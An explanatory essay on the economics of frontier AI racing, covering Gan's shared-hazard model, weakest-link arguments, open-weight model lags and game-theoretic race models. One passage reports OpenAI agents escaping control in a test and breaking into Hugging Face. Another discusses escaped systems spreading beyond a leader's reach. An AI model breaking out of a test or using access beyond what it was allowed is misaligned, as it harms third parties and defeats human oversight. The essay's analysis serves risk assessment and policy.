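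*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, adds up the developers' hazards instead. The November 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its inputs are illustrative, so its percentages describe a scenario rather than a forecast. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output.

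The scenario covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share $x$ of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. It spends a fixed 5% on safety research, and its customers get the rest. If $H(x)$ is the total hazard that builds up over the whole period at research share $x$, then $N$ laboratories together produce

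$$H_{\text{industry}} = \frac{H(x_1) + \dots + H(x_N)}{N}, \qquad P = 1 - \exp(-H_{\text{industry}}),$$

where $P$ is the probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

The laboratories in this model differ in restraint, since their spending on care is fixed. Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over calendar time. At the baseline rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But slowing down also leaves the world exposed for longer at each level, so without gains in safety knowledge it would only increase the risk.

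Some of the starting numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Most of the other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. For example, Gan assumes that each company spends half its computing power on capability research, and sets the reward for arriving early at the level that makes racing companies choose that share. The 18 months and the 75% are therefore assumptions, and the results are what happens when something in the model changes.

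| Three laboratories | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule here means a single research share that binds all the laboratories and maximises their combined payoff. The calculation leaves out losses to the rest of the world, so even the 69-month pace reflects only the laboratories' interests.

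To see why racing is so much faster, consider how much safety a laboratory would want in return for one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the industry accepts the month if it lowers total hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly rate at which the companies discount future income. A racing laboratory accepts it only if the reduction is at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. With three laboratories this comes to 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, as before. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the competition for the prize.

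The half point for shared hazard matters because when a laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, every other reason to hurry has three times as much influence on its decision. Laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research only when they both compete for the prize and ignore the harm to others. If each laboratory counted all of the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would spend 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each laboratory still ignored the harm to the others, it would spend 0.33%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%.

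Whether the prize or shared hazard matters more depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Averaged over the two orders of removing the forces, the prize explains 44% of this gap, compared with 65% in the baseline, and shared hazard explains the larger part.

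The method fails when risk is below about 12%, because no positive reward for speed then makes laboratories settle at a research share of 50%. Discounting and shared hazard already push them past it. Surveys of AI researchers put the median probability of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, below that threshold. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but readers who share the researchers' view can learn little from the baseline numbers.

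Devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk less when laboratories are free to choose their speed. With the dangers and the reward for speed at their baseline values, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 10% lowers the risk from 75% to 67.5%, and raising it to 25% lowers the risk to 53.6%. The laboratories respond to the extra safety by racing harder, and at a 25% share they put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share, a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%.

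### One laboratory slowing down alone

When hazards add up, one of three equally advanced laboratories can at least remove its own contribution by slowing down. If risk depended only on the frontier, slowing down would achieve nothing unless the other two followed. Gan calculates what happens when one laboratory holds itself to a lower research share and the other two respond as they like. Every case below starts from the baseline race, in which all three have a research share of 50% and the risk is 75%.

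| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do | Portion of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A laboratory that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. Most of this reduction comes directly from the laboratory's own slowdown. The hazard formula gives a risk of about 61% if its rivals keep their old pace, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

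How rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, $\Pi$, relative to $B$, the value each laboratory has at the end whether or not it wins. With $N$ laboratories, rivals also slow down if $\Pi/B > N(N-2)$ and speed up if the ratio is lower. With two laboratories, the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down too. With three, the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline ratio, so rivals don't react. With four, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times as large as $B$. A company hoping to lead by example therefore has better prospects in a field of two than in a field of four.

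Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about leading by example. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, summarises the result as a prediction that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, which can leave every firm better off. Credibility matters a lot because, in Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all the laboratories to keep to the coordinated pace would collapse, since each would gain by speeding up again.

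None of this shows whether the leader's restraint reduces risk more than a follower's. Gan's laboratories all start level, so the results apply equally to any of them. If one laboratory were well ahead, its systems would presumably be the most dangerous for much of the period, and its slowing down might remove more than a third of the hazard. Slowing down might also give the others a reason to think they could win. The preprint says that observable leads could change its results.

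The model's one alternative to a binding rule is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from a single shared frontier, so none can get ahead and working faster no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each one's research also affects the hazard and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion. The laboratories therefore slow to the coordinated pace without any limit on research. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real laboratories publish late and keep some results private. Findings published at home would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

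### Does adding developers add risk?

If every developer near the front adds to the danger, more developers should mean more danger. Gan tests this in two ways. In the first, the total hazard at any given research share stays the same however many laboratories there are, so only their behaviour changes. Two laboratories then spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% risk. Three spend 50% and face a 75% risk, as in the baseline. Four or five spend 95%, the upper limit, and face an 81% risk. With each additional laboratory, the others take a smaller fraction of the hazard into account and have one more rival to take the prize from.

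In the second version, each new laboratory adds its own hazard. Laboratories may then race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still increases from one laboratory to five. This numerical result is specific to these inputs, and other inputs could reverse it.

Each new laboratory in these calculations adds its own computers, so the industry gets bigger. A government that broke up a large AI company would instead be splitting existing resources, which is the case Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study. They find that dividing a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes disaster more likely when it arrives. Since total computing power stays the same, the extra danger comes from how each firm divides its share between safety and speed.

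They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, AGI's expected value turns negative even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms race anyway. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same critical level determines whether more resources per firm are good or bad for safety. Extra resources always speed up AGI, but when there are few firms they can also lower the risk, because each firm can do more safety work. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

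Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI under safety risk. The advantage of moving first can cause a race to the bottom, especially if the firms' technologies are very similar. But a firm may instead wait and free-ride on what its rivals learn from their experiments, which can delay deployment beyond what is best for the firms jointly. The waiting firm's caution then depends on another firm taking the risk first.

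Polborn, one of the three researchers behind the result on splitting an industry, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of dangerous activity, even if some value the prize more than others. Whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player.

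## The view that the least careful capable developer decides

In Polborn's model, the most reckless player matters because everybody else ends up matching it. A simpler argument is that the least careful developer matters just as much even if nobody copies it. The leader may handle a dangerous capability well, but others will reach the same level later, and one careless or hostile actor among them is enough to cause a disaster. The leader's care would then delay the danger without removing it.

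Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known version of this argument. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online digest of his paper, defines it as the claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.

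His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make an atomic bomb at home. Even if the first country to discover this had been very careful with its own bombs, cities would still have been destroyed once the method spread. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an essay version of the argument in Aeon, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but calls it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

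A developer counts as "capable" here if it reaches an absolute level of capability, however far it is from the leader. If systems become dangerous at capability 8, a developer at 5 is harmless however careless it is. It becomes a threat when it reaches 8, even if the leader is at 15 by then.

### One holder is enough

Suppose that five developers can each build a dangerous system, and that each independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is

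$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Taken literally, the weakest-link rule puts the total risk from the five equally careful developers at only 10%, the same as the risk from any one of them. The rule fits better when one developer is much less careful than the rest. If four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the fifth has a 40% chance, the total risk is 42%, almost the same as the 41% from five equal developers. Making the fifth as careful as the others would cut the total to 5%, whereas shutting down one of five equal developers would only cut it to 34%.

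The combined risk also depends on whether the five would fail independently. If they all relied on the same training method and it had a hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together, and the combined risk could be as low as 10%.

Whoever causes the disaster may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who all want the best for everyone, any of whom could take a step that affects the others. If each follows its own judgment, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic agent thinks it's a good idea. It therefore happens more often than it should, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

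For example, suppose that publishing a certain AI model would do harm, worth −1 on some scale, and that each laboratory estimates this value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. A single laboratory would wrongly publish 16% of the time. With five equally competent laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from a similar effect at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

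Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is fair for steps that other people can reverse, but weaker for permanent ones, such as putting a model's parameters online.

### When a follower waits and when it gambles

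A follower that could take a dangerous risk won't necessarily want to. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe work out when a follower would want to in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary paper on races between states.

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology at any level up to its own. Afterwards, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance $\alpha$ of moving up a level.

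Deployment can bring victory, a disaster that hits both states, or a harmless failure that lets the race continue. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability $\delta_0$. If it deploys a version one level lower, the probability is only $\delta_1$. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure. If both states deploy in the same period, the state with the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally powerful.

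Stafford and colleagues assign victory a value of 0, defeat $-e$ and disaster $-1$, where $e$ is enmity. They keep $e$ below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Let $a$ be the probability that one attempt with the level-1 version ends the race, by victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this low-tech performance. The table shows the equilibrium with the least risk when the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. This equilibrium holds when $\delta_1$ is low, $\delta_0$ is intermediate and $\alpha$ is low enough or high enough. The threshold $\tau$ depends on the other numbers.

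| Value of $e \times a$ | What the follower does | Effect on risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| At most $2\delta_1$ | Waits, as does the leader | None, the risk is zero either way |
| Between $2\delta_1$ and $\tau$ | Waits | Risk rises |
| Above $\tau$ | Deploys at the limit of its knowledge | Risk falls |

Suppose the states are level and both plan to wait until somebody masters the technology. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is $e/2$. A cautious early attempt would escape that loss with probability $a$ but cause a disaster with probability $\delta_1$. Waiting is therefore better as long as $ea/2 \le \delta_1$, which gives the first threshold.

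For the follower's gamble, take $\delta_0 = 11\%$ and $\delta_1 = 1\%$, the values behind one of their charts, with $a = 14\%$, and suppose that knowledge advances too slowly to matter. The leader uses the level-1 version, which it understands well. Each time it tries, the follower faces a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of defeat. If the follower tries the same version, with its poorer understanding, it faces an 11% chance of disaster. The race goes on until some attempt settles it, so a try by the follower takes the place of one by the leader. The follower gambles when

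$$0.11 < 0.01 + 0.13e, \quad \text{or } e > 0.77.$$

Just below that level of enmity, the follower waits, and the overall risk of disaster is about 7% (1% of the leader's attempts end in disaster, out of the 14% that settle anything). Just above it, half of the deciding attempts come from the follower, and the risk jumps to 43%. A slight increase in enmity can therefore make the follower the main source of danger without any change in either developer's capability. If the follower then catches up, it can use the level-1 version as safely as the leader does, and the risk drops back to 7%.

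The leader may respond by taking more risk too, hoping to win before the follower causes a disaster. Safety research can also backfire. In another of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if $\delta_0$ is below about 17%, but neither does so if it is above 20%. Safety research that reduced $\delta_0$ from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely.

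Stafford and colleagues' results only partly support the weakest-link view. In their model, a follower that is too far behind gives up, so the least careful state matters only if it has a realistic chance of winning. More importantly, the race and its danger both end when somebody wins. That is a reasonable simplification for a weapon that makes its owner dominant, but the vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens when the technology keeps spreading after the first success.

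### How long a lead lasts

Researchers can measure part of this spread by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that open release matters so much for misuse because users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

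Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, and was similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, and TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* had reported about a year in 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

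In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its figures cover only hacking skills. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index, so the gap may have stopped closing.

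The gap could widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories have made it harder to train a rival on their models' outputs. (The article also misreports Epoch's cyber figure as a gap in general intelligence.) Public tests may also understate the gap for open-weight models, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones.

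These lags are all averages or snapshots, and a leader can jump ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

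A lead of four to nine months gives a developer time to test a dangerous capability, warn governments and help software companies fix the flaws it finds. It is far too short to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations, and it does not create a lasting monopoly. The lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly, as the winner-only argument supposes, but otherwise the effect of the leader's caution alone lasts less than a year.

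### What a careful leader can prevent

The disagreement with the leader-determined rule comes down to what happens in those months and afterwards. Suppose the leader is perfectly careful, and four followers would each still have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Let $q$ be the share of each follower's danger that the leader's system, or the time its lead buys, removes. The remaining risk is

$$1-\bigl(1-0.1(1-q)\bigr)^4.$$

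With $q = 0$, the leader has made only itself safe and the risk is 34%. The risk falls to 19% with $q = 0.5$ and to 4% with $q = 0.9$. The leader-determined rule assumes $q = 1$, while the weakest-link view assumes it is close to 0. Nobody has measured $q$, and it probably differs between loss of control and misuse.

Even a careless developer doesn't want to lose control of its system. If the leader works out how to control systems at a given level of capability and publishes the method, followers have some months to learn it before they reach that level, and most would have reason to use it. A leader that still controls its own system could also use that system to find an escaped one and shut it down, and the leader's system would probably be the more capable of the two. This could make $q$ fairly high without anyone dominating the world.

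A safety method protects only if followers apply it, and applying it may slow them down. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a desperate follower knows exactly how big the risk is and takes it anyway. An escaped system could also spread through computers that the leader has no authority or ability to protect, without having to defeat the leader's system directly.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of control during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that an American model caused the breach and a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped with the defence. As the leader-determined rule would predict, the danger came from a developer at the front. But the defence used a follower's weaker model, so it didn't depend on having a careful leader. The incident provides some evidence but doesn't settle the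 matter, partly because a break-in at one company is far less serious than a system that nobody anywhere can stop.

Safety knowledge doesn't help in the same way with misuse, because a hostile user is trying to cause harm. Misuse also involves many more people, since after an open-weight release the least careful holder could be anyone with enough computing power. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. They wouldn't need a large data centre for long, because Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

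Z.ai took some care before releasing GLM-5.3, holding back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Testing can improve a model before its parameters are released, but afterwards Z.ai can no longer limit what users do with it.

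A leader can reduce this danger only by strengthening the targets before the capability spreads. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software before the public could use the model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods for using them.

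The effect went beyond one browser. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts around 1,500 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the increase may reflect higher spending more than capability, since jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch's essay on Mythos notes that spending on finding flaws surged at the same time. Either way, somebody used the lead to repair software, and this is the best evidence that a lead can protect people from later misuse.

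However, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches their computer. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It could do this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A follower's model could therefore exploit the defenders' own work before users receive the repairs. *A year to fix security* credits Project Glasswing with doing a lot of good, but warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, day and night on attacks that need hardly any human involvement.

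In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, the director of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

The hacking evidence fits the weakest-link view only loosely, because most single cyberattacks are not catastrophic. Their damage adds up across attackers, as it does with emissions, so a leader that helps repair half the targets prevents a good deal of harm even if the rest stay exposed. One holder of a dangerous capability is enough to determine the risk only when a single attack could be catastrophic, as with the homemade atomic bomb or perhaps an engineered pandemic. For a pandemic, the leader's few months would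 have to be long enough to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to most of the world, which takes far longer than sending out a browser update.

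## The argument that a careful developer should race ahead

If global safety depends on the leader's care, it seems to follow that the most careful developer should try to become the leader. Some AI companies reason roughly like this, and so do many Americans who want their country to beat China:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
2. The care of whoever builds it first determines the danger to everyone.
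3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. Therefore we should build it first.

The second premise is the leader-determined rule, and the argument is much weaker without it. Under a weakest-link rule, a careful winner achieves little, because a careless developer reaches the same capability later. If developers' hazards add up, a careful newcomer near the front adds to the total, even if only slightly.

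The argument also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that trying to take the lead doesn't change how careful any developer can be.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI system Claude to behave, briefly makes this argument. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, which it calls "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others.

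Anthropic has another reason for wanting to be at the frontier. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need access to the largest models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods don't work on small models at all. This argument is about safety knowledge, so it applies equally to a frontier company in second place.

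In the 2023 statement, Anthropic also acknowledged the danger in this strategy. It warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety research on large models could speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for research, and began releasing it only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

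In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this argument to a country, the United States. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Armstrong and colleagues derived a similar result, in which a bigger lead allows the leader to take more care.

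Some prominent statements from 2026 sound similar but leave out the third premise, about who is more careful. The triple-risk paper quotes President Trump's September declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an August call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Someone who wants the careful developer to lead should be willing to give way to a rival who turns out to be more careful, while someone who wants their own side to win would keep racing. Armstrong and colleagues call this second attitude enmity, and in their model it makes races more dangerous.

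People often fear both unsafe AI and an authoritarian victory. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Aschenbrenner worried about both misaligned AI and a dictatorship with superintelligence. These fears are consistent, since an authoritarian victory could be terrible even if the AI were safe. But the case for racing then rests partly on politics, and it would still hold if China became the more careful side.

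### What a new competitor does to the race

The formula for a race with public information gives a way to test the argument. The leader's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the second developer's is 0.6. The lead is 0.4, so the leader's care is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Now a well-meaning company enters because it thinks 50% is far too high. If we assume for now that it has the same enmity as everyone else, the result depends on how capable it becomes.

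| Entrant's capability | Lead after entry | Leader's care | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 37.5% |

With a capability of 0.9, the entrant loses but is close enough to make the leader give up most of its precautions. With a capability of 1.2, the entrant wins, but the world is more dangerous than before because the old leader is now a close second. Entry reduces risk only if the entrant's lead is larger than the one it eliminates, which in this example requires a capability above 1.4.

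Any value between 0.6 and 1.4 makes matters worse, and a company can't know in advance where it will end up. Even a company that eventually reaches 1.5 would probably pass through the harmful range first. The model leaves out this period, but in a real race somebody might build the decisive system while the newcomer was still catching up.

Under the formula, speeding up is more beneficial for a company that is already in front. If the leader moves from 1.0 to 1.1 and nobody responds, its lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 37.5% without any newcomer. If the second developer speeds up by the same amount, the lead returns to 0.4, and the only lasting effect is that both are more capable. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability before the race starts, so we can't use their model to predict which of these would happen.

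### When developers value safety differently

Real developers differ in how much they value safety, but the model treats them all alike. A defender of racing ahead can therefore reply that this example leaves out the difference their argument depends on.

The runner-up's choice between overtaking and letting the leader win limits the leader's care, so the formula can be adapted by using the runner-up's enmity. Suppose the entrant at 0.9 has an enmity of only 0.1, meaning it would be almost as happy for the leader to win safely as to do so itself. It would then have no wish to overtake even a fully careful leader. The old runner-up at 0.6, whose enmity is still 0.8, continues to limit the leader's care to 0.5, and the risk stays at 50%. A well-meaning entrant in second place therefore does not increase the risk, provided the leader believes in its good intentions.

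A developer's good intentions do less to reduce risk when it is in first place. An entrant with a capability of 1.2 would lead the previous leader, which has a capability of 1.0 and an enmity of 0.8. If the entrant's care goes above 0.25, the previous leader will overtake it, however little the entrant minds losing. A company that cared only about safety would stay out of this race unless it expected its capability to exceed 1.4.

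The reply is much stronger if the current leader doesn't believe in the danger and takes no precautions. Without an entrant, the risk is then 100%. An entrant at 0.9 can't win even by abandoning precautions, so it doesn't change the risk. An entrant at 1.2 can win with any care below 0.2, which lowers the risk to about 80%, and an entrant at 1.5 lowers it to about 50%. Entry can't do harm here, because the leader has no precautions to abandon.

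A company that is more careful than the current leader has a strong argument for racing ahead if the leader would be reckless anyway. But the argument is weak if the leader is using its advantage to be careful, because a serious new rival takes that advantage away.

### Everyone can believe they are the careful one

The third premise is also awkward because every developer can believe it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that Amodei wanted his company to be at the frontier so that it could influence the industry's safety standards, and that Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as misalignment in his competitors' systems. It groups Sam Altman of OpenAI with them. The argument it attributes to him, that American-led AI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives, is at least as much about politics as about safety.

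The paper works out what this belief does to a race between two developers in which the winner takes everything. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $I$ the cost of deploying the system and $D$ the cost of a disaster. A developer thinks that its own system would be safe with probability $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and its rival's with probability $\pi_{\text{rival}}$. The advantage of deploying first instead of second is then

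$$\pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

The last term is the "saviour premium", the benefit a developer sees in keeping a less careful rival from going first. Suppose that $I = 10$, $D = 50$ and the developer considers its own system 80% safe. If it thinks its rival's system is equally safe, it will try to deploy first once winning is worth 12.5. If it thinks the rival's system is only 70% safe, that threshold falls to 6.25. If $D$ is then raised to 100, it will try to deploy first even if winning is worth nothing. So among developers who think their rivals are less careful, those who worry most about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

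If two developers each think they are ten percentage points safer than the other, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hurry. And hurrying can use up a real advantage in safety. In the same model, the probability that a system is safe after $\tau$ years of safety research is

$$\pi = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed at which a developer learns to make its system safe. The main version gives everyone the same $\lambda$. If the careful developer has $\lambda = 0.6$ and its rival has $\lambda = 0.4$, the careful one reaches 70% after two years and the rival reaches 70% after three. Being 50% faster at safety research gains the world nothing if the careful developer deploys a third sooner than its rival would have.

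A defender can fairly answer that some developer must be the most careful, even if many claim to be. Outsiders might be able to identify it by inspecting what the developers do. But a developer's own confidence is weak evidence because, much as in the unilateralist's curse, the company that most overestimates the safety of its own system will tend to be the most eager to go first.

### Would holding back prevent anything?

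The name "suicide region" comes from the main version of the same paper, in which the two players are states whose systems are equally safe. If $S$ is the loser's share of the prize, the first state to deploy and the one that follows can expect

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

A disaster harms both states equally, so the term $(1-\pi)D$ appears in a state's payoffs for going first and for going second, and cancels when the state compares them. Going first is therefore better once $V$ exceeds $I/((1-2S)\pi)$, however large $D$ is.

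With $I = 10$, $\pi = 0.8$ and a payoff of zero for the loser, this threshold is 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected value only when $L$ is above zero, which requires $V$ to be above 25 if $D = 50$ and above 37.5 if $D = 100$. The values of $V$ between 12.5 and this higher threshold form the suicide region, which widens as the disaster gets bigger. In this region, a state deploys a system that it expects to make it worse off, because it expects to be even worse off if its rival deploys first.

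All of this depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't, which is the first premise of the race-ahead argument in mathematical form. The paper contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state preserves the peace by holding back, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a better deterrent. It defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

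Even on that assumption, the result does little to support racing, because each state races in response to the other and both would be better off if neither deployed. One proposed remedy is a windfall clause that gives the loser a share of the prize. In the example with $D = 100$, a guaranteed 40% share would remove the incentive to deploy too early, though a dominant winner might refuse to pay.

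Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion because, in their model, nobody causes a disaster if both states pause. Whether two equally capable states pause often depends on trust, but this changes when one state is ahead. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with the same 15% risk from a racing winner. The first column shows how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

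| Cost of losing control (safe victory = 1) | Leader | Follower | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Races | Races | 15% |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Pauses | Races | 5.7% |
| Above 3.6 | Pauses | Pauses | 0% |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation in the middle row "Subversion", because the follower takes advantage of the leader's caution. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Even so, the world is much safer than if both raced. (A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing is closer to very cautious development than to stopping.)

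This model is probably the best formal support for wanting a careful state in front. In it, a leader that gives up speed cuts the risk by more than 60% even if its rival keeps racing, and if the danger seems great enough, the rival has no reason to race either. But the lead reduces risk only because the leader stops pushing ahead. The model also assumes the lead already exists, so it leaves out any danger created in gaining it.

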